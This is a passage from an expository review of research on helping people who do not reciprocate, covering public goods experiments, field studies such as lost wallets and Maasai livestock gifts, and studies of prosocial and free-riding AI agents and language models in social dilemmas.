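Suri and Watts also found that for every point the generous programs gave beyond what people in those network positions normally gave, the 20 human players gave between 0.8 and 1.38 extra points, depending on the shape of the network. This response is large, but it is below the 1.5 points a contributor needs to break even at this return. A person who gave as much as the programs did would have ended up somewhat poorer than by giving the usual amount, while their neighbours ended up richer.

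Another 20 games placed the generous programs in adjacent pairs, so some people had two as neighbours and others had none. People with two generous neighbours gave more than people with none, but less than people with one had given in the earlier games. Suri and Watts conclude that too many unconditional cooperators invite free riding. People two steps away from a program gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given in all-human games. The programs increased giving only among their direct neighbours, so a few steady contributors would do the most good spread across many groups.

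### Cooperators who accept repeated losses

People who play many games with a known last round tend to start defecting earlier and earlier. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) examined whether this continues until nobody cooperates. Over 20 consecutive weekdays, 94 people played up to 400 games of ten rounds each, with a new anonymous partner in every game. In each round, two cooperators earned 5 points each and two defectors 3 each. If only one player cooperated, that player earned 1 and the defector 7.

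For about a week, players defected earlier and earlier in their games, and then this shift stopped. By then 58 of the players had learned to defect in the last few rounds. The other 36, almost 40 per cent, hardly ever defected first. From the seventh day on, each of them cooperated for as long as their partner did in at least 80 per cent of games. Mao and colleagues call them resilient cooperators. They earned about as much as the other players on the first day and significantly less on every later day.

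These players were conditional cooperators. Once a partner defected, they defected for the rest of that game, so a partner could exploit them only once per game. Unusually, they kept starting new games cooperatively after hundreds of such losses. Their retaliation determines when a selfish partner does best to defect, as the payoffs for a ten-round game show.

| Partner defects from | Partner earns against a resilient cooperator | Partner earns against an unconditional cooperator |
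|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 34 | 70 |
| Round 5 | 42 | 62 |
| Round 9 | 50 | 54 |
| Round 10 | 52 | 52 |
| Never | 50 | 50 |

A selfish player should wait until the last round to defect against a resilient cooperator, but should defect immediately against an unconditional one. The experiment is therefore evidence that patient conditional cooperators can sustain cooperation, but not that people who never retaliate can.

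Mao and colleagues used a simulation to test whether the resilient cooperators had stopped the decline. They modelled selfish players who learned from experience which round to defect in. Without resilient cooperators, these players eventually defected from the first round. With 40 per cent resilient cooperators, cooperation lasted for at least 4,000 games. About 10 per cent was enough to prevent a complete collapse, though no experiment has yet tested that threshold. Cooperation in the real games began unusually high, at over 80 per cent, and participants could have guessed that they would keep meeting the same people.

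Some of the resilient cooperators cited their partners' welfare as a reason for cooperating, and others cited fairness or guilt. Several thought cooperating was in their own interest in such a long experiment. One player who had given up on cooperating described repeatedly being cheated in the final rounds and watching the daily bonus shrink before starting to defect first.

### Hostility towards generous people

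Some people punish those who give the most, so exploitation is not a steady contributor's only risk. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the four-player game with the same payoffs as in the earlier examples. Groups stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had given and could then anonymously pay 1 token to take 3 from another member. Herrmann and colleagues call punishment antisocial if the target gave at least as much as the punisher.

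Antisocial punishment was common in Muscat and Athens and rare in Boston and Melbourne. In some cities people punished high contributors as harshly as free riders. Cooperation was lower where antisocial punishment was more common. When punishment was available, average contributions ranged from 29 to 90 per cent of the tokens across cities.

Revenge seems to be one motive for antisocial punishment, since people who had just lost tokens to a punisher did more of it in the next round. They could not know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. A steady contributor who never punishes anyone could therefore be punished for what other cooperators did.

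Competition for partners is another motive for punishing high contributors. Pleasant and Barclay (2018), in *Why Hate the Good Guy?*, had people play a public goods game with punishment. Some of them knew that others would later choose partners for a second game, in which being trusted was valuable. These participants punished high contributors more than participants who had no second game. Pleasant and Barclay suggest that people who give little try to stop others from making them look bad. So although partner choice can reward generosity, it also gives less generous people a reason to punish it.

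People sometimes reject very generous members even without fines. *Do-gooder derogation in children* cites an experiment in which adults expelled members who gave too much as often as members who gave too little. But hostility is not the usual response. According to The Conversation's *Why we sometimes hate the good guy*, about 20 per cent of punishment in such experiments falls on the most cooperative members. Weber and Murnighan's participants rated the steady contributor as fairer than an ordinary member of a control group, but these participants could not punish anyone and were not competing for partners.

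Generosity also seems safer among people who know one another. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* reports that members of real communities gave more to people they considered generous, and were less likely to exploit or punish them. These are correlations, so people may simply have rated their friends as generous.

### When a steady contributor draws others in

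These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differ in who could respond to the contributor and how. Others need to know that someone is giving, and a contribution made first and in public has a clear effect. But that visibility can also provoke rivals who are competing for partners and can punish the contributor. A contributor also needs to stay with the same people long enough to benefit from their response. If partners change after every round, any extra generosity the contributor prompts goes to someone else.

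A steady contributor's effect depends mostly on who else is in the group. Suppose a steady contributor in the four-player game gives 20 tokens every round, one member never gives, and the other two are conditional cooperators, who give the average of what the rest of the group gave in the previous round. The conditional cooperators settle at 10 tokens each. If the steady contributor also copied the others' average, all three would gradually stop giving, and everyone would end each round with 20 tokens.

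| Member | Gives | Ends with if m is 0.4 | Ends with if m is two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady contributor | 20 | 16 | 26.7 |
| Each conditional cooperator | 10 | 26 | 36.7 |
| Free rider | 0 | 36 | 46.7 |

The steady contributor keeps cooperation going in both cases, but is worse off for it at the lower return and better off at the higher one. If the other three were all free riders, the contributor would end with only 8 tokens at the lower return and 13.3 at the higher.

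Real conditional cooperators may respond less than this. *New Insights into Conditional Cooperation and Punishment from a Strategy Method Experiment* (2011) finds that they fall further short of the others' average contribution when the others' contributions are more unequal. They therefore give less when one person gives 20 tokens and another gives nothing than when two people give 10 each.

### Helping the group and helping the free rider

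In this example, the free rider gains the most without changing its behaviour. The steady contributor benefits the group by influencing the two conditional cooperators, and the free rider benefits only because the group can't exclude anyone from the pool. Evidence that steady giving helps groups is therefore not evidence that helping free riders makes them cooperate. That evidence may still justify contributing to a pool that includes a free rider, if stopping would also drive away the conditional cooperators.

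The case for helping a free rider is weaker if the contributor can choose who benefits. By giving the same tokens to the two conditional cooperators alone, the contributor could keep their support without rewarding the free rider. A gift directly to a free rider helps the others only if they see it and become more generous. They might instead conclude that people who give nothing do just as well.

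Someone who is unable to contribute cannot follow a steady contributor's example, so any effect on the group has to come through the other members. The others have less reason to see helping that person as rewarding free riding, and may take it as a sign that the group would look after them too. None of the experiments with steady contributors included a member who was unable to contribute.

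## Help without return in daily life

Most laboratory experiments leave out the friendships, family ties and reputations that accompany helping in daily life. Field studies include them but are harder to interpret, because a helper may gain something that nobody measured. For each kind of help, it therefore matters whether the recipient was unwilling or unable to reciprocate, and what the helper might have gained from someone else.

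### Small favours

Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues studied the least demanding kind of help in *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (2023). They analysed 41 hours of video of everyday life among speakers of eight languages, including Siwu in Ghana, Cha'palaa in Ecuador and Murrinhpatha in northern Australia. People signalled a need for immediate help 1,100 times, for example by asking for a knife or struggling to reach a light switch. This happened every two to three minutes on average.

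In the 950 cases that ended in help, refusal or silence, people helped 79 per cent of the time, refused 9 per cent and ignored the request 11 per cent. They helped friends and neighbours as readily as relatives. People who refused gave a reason in 67 of 90 cases, while people who helped hardly ever gave one. Rossi and colleagues take this as a sign that people in all eight communities expect help with small things. Murrinhpatha speakers ignored requests more often than average, which one of the researchers suspects is a way of coping with persistent demands for goods and services.

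The recipients could reciprocate, and at this rate of requests they would often have had the chance within minutes. Rossi and colleagues did not follow what happened to people who kept refusing, so conditional cooperators could have produced the whole pattern. The study still gives some support to the view that helping is a carried-over habit, because people who grant four requests in five, many times a day, have had plenty of practice at helping without working out what they will get in return.

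### Lost wallets

A lost wallet usually belongs to a stranger. For *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had research assistants hand in 17,303 wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels, post offices, museums, police stations and similar places in 40 countries. Each assistant told an employee that they had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left. The wallets were transparent cases containing a shopping list, business cards with the supposed owner's email address and usually a key. Some also held money.

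Employees contacted the owners of 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those containing the equivalent of $13.45. The researchers also tried a larger sum in three countries. They asked academic economists and members of the American public to predict the results for the United States.

| Money in the wallet | Reported in the US, UK and Poland | Public's prediction for the US | Economists' prediction for the US |
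|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

Concern for the owner cannot by itself explain why people returned more wallets when the wallets held more money, unless finders valued the owner's money more than their own. If a finder puts a weight a on the owner's money, each extra dollar changes the appeal of returning the wallet by a − 1, because the finder gives up a dollar and the owner gains it. Cohn and colleagues therefore add a dislike of seeing oneself as a thief. If this dislike grows by t for each dollar, returning the wallet becomes more attractive as the amount rises when a + t is above 1. With the average weight of 0.10 that Goeree and colleagues estimated in the laboratory, t would have to be above 0.9. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

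Wallets with a key give better evidence of a wish to help, because a key is valuable to the owner and useless to the finder. Employees reported wallets with money and a key 9.2 percentage points more often than wallets with the same money and no key.

The owners had never helped these employees and were unlikely to do so. They might have offered a reward, but survey respondents did not expect a bigger one for returning more money. Security cameras and the presence of other people did not explain the effect of money either. It is unclear why employees reported so many wallets that contained no money. Some may have thought of lost property as part of their job. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, suggests that the person who handed in the wallet set an example of honesty. On balance, the experiment supports the view that people value helping, or at least not being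 thieves, though a habit of returning other people's property would produce much the same results.

Low return rates do not necessarily mean that people are indifferent. In China, employees reported only 7 per cent of the wallets without money. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China*, point out that ordinary people in China seldom use email. The researchers handed in 660 wallets without money in Beijing and Shanghai, each with a code that let the finder call the owner through the messaging app WeChat. Finders reported 59.3 per cent of them. The two experiments differed in other ways, and Hung and colleagues warn against comparing the rates directly. They also found in an online experiment that an empty wallet made people more suspicious of a scam.

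SDSN's *World Happiness Report 2025* concludes that people are much too pessimistic about others' kindness, because finders return wallets about twice as often as people expect. Cohn and colleagues' results suggest that this pessimism depends on how much money the wallet holds. Their American respondents underestimated how often people return wallets containing a lot of money, but the return rate they predicted for wallets without money was far above the actual rate in the three countries combined.

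### Gifts that create no debt

Among the Maasai, herders in East Africa, some partners have a standing duty to help each other without keeping accounts, in a relationship called *osotua* ("umbilical cord"). According to *Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2016), a partner may ask for livestock only when in need, and only for as much as they need. The other must give if they can without endangering their own survival. A gift creates no debt, and it is improper even to talk of repayment. The Maasai also have ordinary loans of livestock, called *esile*, which the borrower or the borrower's heirs must repay.

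Aktipis and colleagues compared the two systems in a simulation. Two families each begin with 70 animals and need at least 64 to live on. Herds grow by about 3.4 per cent a year, but each year a herd has a one in ten chance of losing about 30 per cent of its animals to drought or disease. A family that stays below 64 for two years in a row drops out of the simulation.

Suppose a herd of 70 falls to 49. Ordinary growth would take about eight years to bring it back to 64, so without help the family will drop out. A partner with 100 animals can give the missing 15 and still have 85. A partner with only 70 can spare just 6, and the family remains in danger. Under the debt rules, the partner would also refuse if an earlier loan was outstanding or the request exceeded a credit limit.

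Pairs who gave according to need survived longest, and pairs who never exchanged animals did worst. Giving by need also produced the strongest correlation between partners' survival times and the least inequality. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that partners' survival times rise and fall together perfectly, and a Gini coefficient of 0 means that everyone is equally wealthy.

| | No exchange | Loans | Gifts according to need |
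|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between partners' survival times | −0.01 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Gini coefficient of wealth | 0.576 | 0.516 | 0.418 |

Giving according to need works better than lending because disasters are unpredictable. Aktipis and colleagues explain that a strict exchange would serve two people well if one always ran short on Tuesdays and the other on Fridays. The Human Generosity Project's *What are “Need-Based Transfers”?* uses the same distinction between predictable and unpredictable needs to explain why the Maasai have both systems. The anthropologist Lee Cronk has seen similar help among ranchers, who turn up after an emergency and expect no repayment. Cronk, quoted by the John Templeton Foundation, says they want to keep every ranch in the community going "because they need each other".

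In osotua, partners cheat if they ask without need or refuse to give when able, but not if they simply receive more than they give over a lifetime. Cheats would have trouble hiding their wealth, because livestock are easy to see. Among 183 Mukogodo Maasai herders in Kenya, the number of animals in a man's herd almost perfectly predicted how many he owned.

The rules still depend on both partners following them. In the simulation, neither system consistently did better than no exchange unless partners granted at least 80 per cent of the requests they could meet. Aktipis and colleagues call giving by need dominant, but they also compare the choice between need and debt to a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by doing what the other does. On this comparison, giving by need is the better of two stable arrangements, and a herder whose partner tracks debts may do better to track them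 too.

*In need-based sharing, sharing is more important than need* (Lightner, Pisor and Hagen, 2023) extended the simulation to groups of up to 16 and allowed both kinds of cheating. Requests from people who were not in need did little or no harm, as long as people in real need still asked. Refusals always reduced the share of herders who survived for 50 years, especially in larger groups. Lightner and colleagues conclude that people who cannot tell whether a request is genuine should err on the side of giving.

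This is good advice for a group but may not be for an individual. In each run, every member had the same chance of refusing, so the simulation could not show how one stingy herder would fare among generous ones. A stingy herder in a pair risks losing the only person who might help later, while one in a group of 16 still has other partners to ask. The temptation to free ride therefore probably grows with group size, and refusals also become more harmful to everyone else.

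Osotua supports the view that helping someone who gives nothing back at the time can benefit the helper. The recipient cannot reciprocate after a disaster, but the help keeps alive a partner who may be the luckier one next time. This reason for helping disappears if the partner will never again have animals to spare.

### Food for households that produce little

Foragers sometimes tolerate one-sided sharing for much longer. Lightner and colleagues review older fieldwork among the Dobe !Kung of southern Africa, who kept little or no track of who had given meat to whom and seldom punished able-bodied people who regularly ate more than their share. Among the Meriam, who live on an island between Australia and New Guinea, in most pairs of households that shared food, one household gave and the other only received.

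The able-bodied !Kung are some of the clearest free riders in the field evidence, since they could have hunted or gathered more. But people who produced too little to share were fairly uncommon, so tolerating them may not have taken much from everyone else. The Meriam figures are harder to interpret because a household that never gets food back from one neighbour may get it from another, or may gain standing as a provider, as signalling theory would predict. Refusing to share can also be awkward, and Aktipis and colleagues note that large game, which foragers share most widely, is the hardest food to conceal.

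Lightner and colleagues also mention the possibility that Meriam norms treat sharing food as good in itself, which would support the view that people value helping for its own sake. Patterns of food sharing alone cannot distinguish this motive from a wish for status, because either motive would lead households to give without being repaid.

### Gifts to strangers

Giving money to people in need is common. The Charities Aid Foundation's *World Giving Report reveals factors that increase generosity to good causes* (2026) describes a survey of more than 60,000 people in 105 countries. In 2025, 61 per cent of people gave money, down from 64 per cent in 2024, and the average gift was 1 per cent of income. According to the foundation's *Donor Insights*, 36 per cent gave directly to people in need, 34 per cent to charities and 23 per cent for religious reasons. The foundation's definition of direct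 giving excludes gifts to family and friends.

Most of these recipients were probably unable to give anything back to the donor, but donors may have benefited in other ways. People were far more likely to support charities that work locally (56 per cent) or nationally (55 per cent) than those that work across many countries (22 per cent). People gave 1.7 per cent of their income on average in countries where over 80 per cent feel they belong to their local community, and 0.6 per cent in countries where less than half do. Local donors may gain a good reputation or benefit from living in a better place, which would fit the view that helping can benefit the helper. They may also care more about people nearby. The comparison between countries does not show which of these reasons matters more, particularly since every country in the high-belonging group is in Africa or Asia.

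How much people help strangers can change quickly. The World Happiness Report's *Caring and sharing* finds that in 2024 helping strangers was still 18 per cent more common worldwide than in 2017–19, after a surge during the pandemic. Evolved dispositions cannot have changed in five years, so the rise must come from changes in need, opportunity or social norms.

Donating a kidney to a stranger demands far more than donating money. The recipient has no way to return the favour, and the donor often does not know who it will be. Donors go through lengthy medical and psychological screening, so they are unlikely to be acting from a misapplied everyday habit. They may win admiration, but there are much easier ways to get it. Kruti Vekaria, Abigail Marsh and colleagues reported in 2017 that people who had given a kidney to a stranger were also unusually willing to give up money for people they were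 not close to. This is some of the best evidence that a few people put a high prosocial weight on strangers' welfare, although the researchers tested donors only after the donation, and donating may have changed how they saw themselves.

Wikipedia's editors help readers who mostly never edit an article, though many of them could. In 2013, Yann Algan, Yochai Benkler and colleagues compared the editing records of 850 contributors with their choices in online public goods and trust games. Those who reciprocated more in the games contributed more to Wikipedia, as did those who cared more about their image among other editors. Altruism in the games did not predict contributions. Editors therefore seem to respond mainly to each other, and readers benefit as free riders do from a shared pool that conditional cooperators maintain. This case supports the view that helping can benefit the helper, through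 standing in a community, more than the view that concern for readers motivates editors.

### The unlucky and the unwilling

Researchers who study deservingness ask whether people help someone more readily when that person is not to blame for being in need. Lightner and colleagues tested a similar question with 218 Maasai in northern Tanzania. Participants imagined that they owned 20 cows and that an osotua partner had asked for some. In one version the partner had suffered a drought, and in the other he wanted to pay the bridewealth for a second wife. Participants offered 2.8 cows on average after the drought and 2.4 for the marriage, and only one offered nothing. Need therefore affected how much people said they would give, but hardly affected whether they would give at all. However, the man who wants a second wife is not shirking, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people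 treat free riders.

In a 2014 study of Danes and Americans, Lene Aarøe and Michael Bang Petersen had some participants read about a man on welfare who had always worked until he was injured and was eager to work again. Others read about a healthy man who had never had a regular job and did not want one. People in both countries were much more willing to support welfare for the injured man. Danes were more generous than Americans when they knew nothing about the recipient, but this difference almost disappeared when they read either description.

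A 2007 experiment by Christina Fong measured giving rather than opinions about welfare. Participants could give real money to welfare recipients who differed in how much they seemed to want work. Those who described themselves as the most humanitarian and egalitarian responded strongly to this information, and gave more to recipients who seemed industrious. A pure altruist who put the same weight on everyone else's payoff would have given the same amount regardless of how industrious the recipient seemed.

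People in these experiments might be choosing good future partners without realising it, since someone who is eager to work is not only blameless but also more likely to repay the help one day. The habit view and the argument for conditional cooperation both predict this. Wim van Oorschot's comparison of European countries (2006) counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Europeans ranked old people as the most deserving of help, closely followed by the sick and disabled, with the unemployed well below them. Old people have little time left to repay help, but they may have contributed in the past. The cleanest test would therefore be help for people whose disability has always kept them from contributing. Van Oorschot's comparison does not isolate this group, because its category of sick and disabled people includes many who have worked.

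### Do laboratory games predict helping outside?

Many critics think that anonymous games remove what explains daily helping. Rossi and colleagues observe that in many communities people know the identity and family connections of almost everyone they deal with. Economic games also tend to involve large and unusual decisions, often with a day's wages or more at stake, whereas most requests at home are for something like a knife. Raihani and Bshary compare six explanations of why people help in anonymous one-off games. According to five of them, helping in the game itself brings the player no advantage, because the behaviour evolved for situations with future partners, observers or different payoffs. According to the sixth, which is based on competition between groups, it might bring an advantage.

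Studies that directly compare people's behaviour in games with their behaviour elsewhere have had mixed results. In the Wikipedia study, reciprocity in games correlated with contributions outside them. But Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez (2019) had people play several standard games and then gave them opportunities to help in more natural settings. Participants' choices in the games explained little of their behaviour in those settings.

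Games may also exaggerate generosity. In a disguised dictator game that Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer published in 2013, a man at a Las Vegas bus stop gave people casino chips that he said he had no time to cash, while another stranger waited nearby. None of the people who did not know they were in an experiment shared the chips, whereas dictators in laboratories commonly give away a quarter or more of their money. Laboratory players know that someone is studying them, and being asked how to divide money may suggest that they should share it.

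Another response is to add the missing relationships to the games. *People's desire to reciprocate acts of kindness is surprisingly robust* (Reynolds, 2020) describes an experiment by David Melamed and colleagues in which people could give tokens to others. They gave more to those who had helped them, those who had been generous to third parties, and those who would tell observers about the gift. They also gave more after receiving help from someone else. These reasons rarely weakened one another when several applied at once. A neighbour who helps may have all of them together, so finding one possible return does not show that it was the motive.

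Defenders of laboratory games can reply that people also help anonymously outside the laboratory. The employees who reported lost wallets did not know they were in an experiment, and people who donate a kidney to a stranger give up more than any game could require. Relationships therefore cannot explain all daily helping, even if they explain most of it.

The strangers in the wallet and casino-chip experiments were in different positions, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The wallet's owner had lost something that belonged to them, and the finder could see what it was. The stranger at the bus stop had no claim to the chips and no visible need for them. A standard dictator game resembles the bus stop, since the giver usually knows nothing about the recipient. Games would probably predict daily helping better if experimenters told players why the other person had nothing,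 because people use that information to distinguish someone who is unlucky from someone who is unwilling.

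## Artificial agents that help without return

The designer of a software agent can choose how much weight it gives to others' payoffs, whereas researchers can only infer the weight that people give. This choice matters more now that agents built on language models trade, negotiate and share resources for their users. Agents that help whether or not others reciprocate could avoid the mutual refusal that leaves everyone worse off. But when such an agent helps one that never reciprocates, the helping agent's user bears the loss.

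### Learning agents with a share in others' rewards

Early work used reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error. A simple way to make such an agent prosocial is to train it on its own reward plus a share of its partners' rewards. In 2018, Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer showed that making just one agent prosocial could help a group of learners reach the good outcome in stag hunts and raise that agent's own long-run reward.

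Suppose two hunters get a reward of 4 each if both go after a stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. A selfish learner does better with the stag only if its partner's chance of choosing the stag is above 75 per cent. For a learner that values its partner's reward as much as its own, the threshold is 37.5 per cent. It therefore keeps trying for the stag longer, which gives its partner time to learn that joining in is worthwhile.

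The same approach fails in the donation game, where refusing to give is better whatever the partner does. A selfish learner paired with a prosocial agent would learn to give nothing and receive 3 every round.

Other researchers put agents with fixed strategies among the learners. In 2021, Nicolas Anastassacos, Julian García and colleagues studied learners playing a game with reputations. The learners often settled on bad outcomes when left to themselves. Fixed agents helped steer them towards cooperation, especially when the learners also received an extra reward for strategies that do well against copies of themselves. Like steady human contributors, the fixed agents were useful because others had a reason to respond to them.

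### A weight on total welfare

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, make a more general case for prosocial agents. In their model, which dates from May 2026, an agent maximises

own payoff + λ × (sum of everyone's payoffs, including its own).

An agent with λ = 0 is selfish. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, helping lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the total by 2, so it changes the agent's score by 2λ − 1. The agent helps if λ is above one half. This change does not depend on what its partner does, so the agent helps even a defector, losing 1 while the defector gains 3. In the four-player public goods game, each token contributed lowers the agent's own payoff by 0.6 and raises the total by 0.6, so the agent contributes only if λ is above 1.

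Because the total includes the agent's own payoff, λ corresponds to a prosocial weight of λ/(1 + λ) in models of human preferences. For example, a λ of one half is a prosocial weight of one third. However large λ is, the agent never values others more than itself.

### What contracts cannot reach

Economists usually try to change the rules rather than the agents. Mechanism design is the study of rules, such as fines, rewards and contracts, that lead selfish agents to good outcomes. Huang and colleagues argue that rules alone are not enough, because no contract can distinguish every situation that matters. They model a contract's language as a division of all possible situations into cells. The contract can depend on the cell but not on the situation within it. If the best joint action varies within a cell, any single rule for that cell will sometimes be wrong.

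Hidden effort causes a similar problem. Suppose agents in the donation game can help carefully, which costs 1 and brings the partner 3, or carelessly, which costs 0.2 and brings the partner 1. A fine of 2 for refusing makes selfish agents help. But if nobody can verify how careful they were, they help carelessly, and each gets 0.8 a round instead of 2. Helping carefully rather than carelessly lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.8 and raises the total by 1.2, so an agent does it voluntarily if λ is above two thirds.

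Huang and colleagues prove that a mechanism loses some welfare on average if it always leaves some situations in which no welfare-maximising outcome is an equilibrium for selfish agents. The average loss is at least the probability of the least likely situation multiplied by the smallest possible welfare gap between the best outcome and a worse one. But if λ is large enough and the agents can recognise the best outcome, that outcome is an equilibrium in every situation.

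The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. If no best outcome is an equilibrium, selfish agents who reach an equilibrium must end up with a worse outcome. The theorem's importance therefore depends on how often the assumption holds. According to Huang and colleagues, it holds in prisoner's dilemmas if some act of defection leaves the same evidence as cooperation, or if the gain from defecting exceeds the largest reward or penalty the rules allow. It fails if contracts can cover everything relevant, or if payments can be unlimited. The May version of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* claims that "no realistic mechanism" can remove the loss, while the conference listing has "no common mechanism". Both phrases are looser than the theorem, which covers only mechanisms that meet the assumption.

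The result for prosocial agents also has limits. The agents may still fail to coordinate, because making the best outcome an equilibrium does not rule out worse equilibria. They must also know which action is best in situations that the contract cannot distinguish. Huang and colleagues note that in some traffic-routing games, a similar kind of altruism makes outcomes worse.

The theory also assumes that all agents share the same λ. Huang and colleagues prove that in a strict dilemma, where defecting is always individually better, every agent earns more when all cooperate than when all defect. They conclude that prosociality benefits each agent, but their proof compares an entirely prosocial population with an entirely selfish one. The case against unconditional help concerns mixed populations, in which selfish agents do better than the prosocial agents they meet.

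### Prosocial instructions in practice

Huang and colleagues tested five language models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast. Two copies of a model played a single prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt. In some versions, each player also chose between high and low effort, which could not be observed under any contract. The researchers told some players to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's, and gave the rest no goal. Players had no contract, a written agreement that nobody enforced, or a contract that a computer program enforced.

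The table shows how often players reached the best joint outcome in prisoner's dilemmas with hidden effort, averaged over the five models.

| | Told to maximise own payoff | Given no goal | Told to maximise the group's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0% | 9% | 99.5% |
| Unenforced agreement | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Enforced contract | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |

Enforced contracts raised cooperation among selfish players to 82 per cent, but many of them cooperated with low effort, as the theory predicts. Without hidden effort, prosocial players reached the best outcome only 16 percentage points more often than selfish players under enforced contracts, a difference that was not statistically significant.

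The last column mainly shows that models follow instructions, because a player whose only goal is the group's payoff no longer faces a dilemma. The middle column is more informative. An unenforced agreement raised success from 9 to 89 per cent among players with no stated goal. The published example prompt included an instruction to honour the commitment, so the models may not have kept their promises spontaneously. Still, the result suggests that a narrow disposition to keep agreements can achieve nearly as much in these games as a general concern for everyone's welfare.

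In a longer game, five agents fished from a lake that held at most 100 tons. The fish left at the end of each month doubled, up to that limit, so the agents could take 10 tons each every month, or 600 tons together over a year. In other versions, growth was unpredictable. Averaged over all contract conditions, groups of five prosocial agents caught about 120 tons more than groups of five selfish ones, and their lakes survived about four months longer. Unenforced agreements added only about 30 tons. Enforced contracts reduced the catch by about 28 tons when growth was predictable, because the models set limits that were too strict and seldom revised them.

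### When only some agents are prosocial

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that one selfish agent can make the lake collapse, and that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones unless agents can certify their prosociality to each other. Even without a collapse, an agent that cares only about the total is easy to exploit because it does not care who gets the fish. If one agent insists on taking 30 tons a month, the other four can keep the total at its maximum by taking 5 tons each. Over a year, the greedy agent gets 360 tons and each of the others gets 60, but the prosocial agents have no reason to object because the total is still 600.

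Huang and colleagues' experiments could not reveal this problem, because the best outcome for the group was also equal. An objective that takes inequality into account, as some models of human preferences do, would give agents a reason to resist. But their help would then depend on what others do.

Language models do not seem to have a large λ by default. Huang and colleagues estimated it from games without contracts or stated goals, and got 0.11 for GPT-5.4 and zero for GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, with an estimate of 4.1 that they treat as a lower bound. It was the only model above 0.5, the value needed to help a defector in the donation game.

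### Models that keep contributing

Other experiments have found that current models contribute even when it benefits nobody. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) reports on five models in a game about preventing a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, an equal share of which is 20 per player, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, there is a known probability that everyone loses it. Reaching the target is best for the group if the risk of disaster is above one half, and contributing nothing is best if it is below.

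In one part of the study, a single model played with five scripted partners who never contributed. One player can give at most 40 units, so the group could not reach the target and the best choice was to give nothing. No model consistently made that choice. The table shows the models' average contributions over ten rounds, split at the point where the target became unreachable even if everyone gave the maximum from then on.

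| Model | While the target was still possible | After it was out of reach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 0.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 0.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.1 | 29.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 11.1 | 30.7 |

The models were not told that their partners followed a script, so they could reasonably contribute at first in case others joined in. A player who gives 2 units a round while the rest give nothing cannot be sure of failure until six rounds have passed. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost completely stopped giving once failure was certain, but Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept giving.

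These late contributions did not help the free riders, although they look like unconditional help. A pool that misses its target benefits nobody, so an altruist who understood the game would also have stopped contributing. Four of the models also contributed when the risk of disaster was zero, which was equally pointless. Grok 4.20 gave 37.4 of its 40 units, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B gave between 18 and 21, and GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing.

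The instructions explain part of this. The standard prompt told players that the group "must" reach the target but gave them no individual goal. When a different prompt told players that only their own final payoff mattered, contributions at zero risk fell to 0.3 units for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 4.8 for Qwen3-235B. Grok 4.20 still gave 36.7. Most of the models therefore contributed by default, but a clear instruction could override this.

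For every model except Grok 4.20, the type of scripted partner explained at least 69 per cent of the variation in contributions, and the risk of disaster explained very little. But Qwen3-235B responded in the wrong direction, giving more to partners who gave nothing.

### Models that free ride

Other studies have found that some models give much less. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a 2025 study by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues that used public goods games where players could pay to punish. Older language models contributed between 69 and 94 per cent, while reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, contributed between 27 and 63 per cent. Models in OpenAI's o1 and o3 series explicitly reasoned their way to free riding.

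Free riding is no longer limited to reasoning models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), Qwen3-30B and GPT-4o in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points. In single games with no special rules, all the models except GPT-4o nearly always defected.

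GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games, which lowered its payoff. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, it averaged −0.13, so it did worse than it would have if everyone, itself included, had defected. The other models averaged between 0.09 and 0.14.

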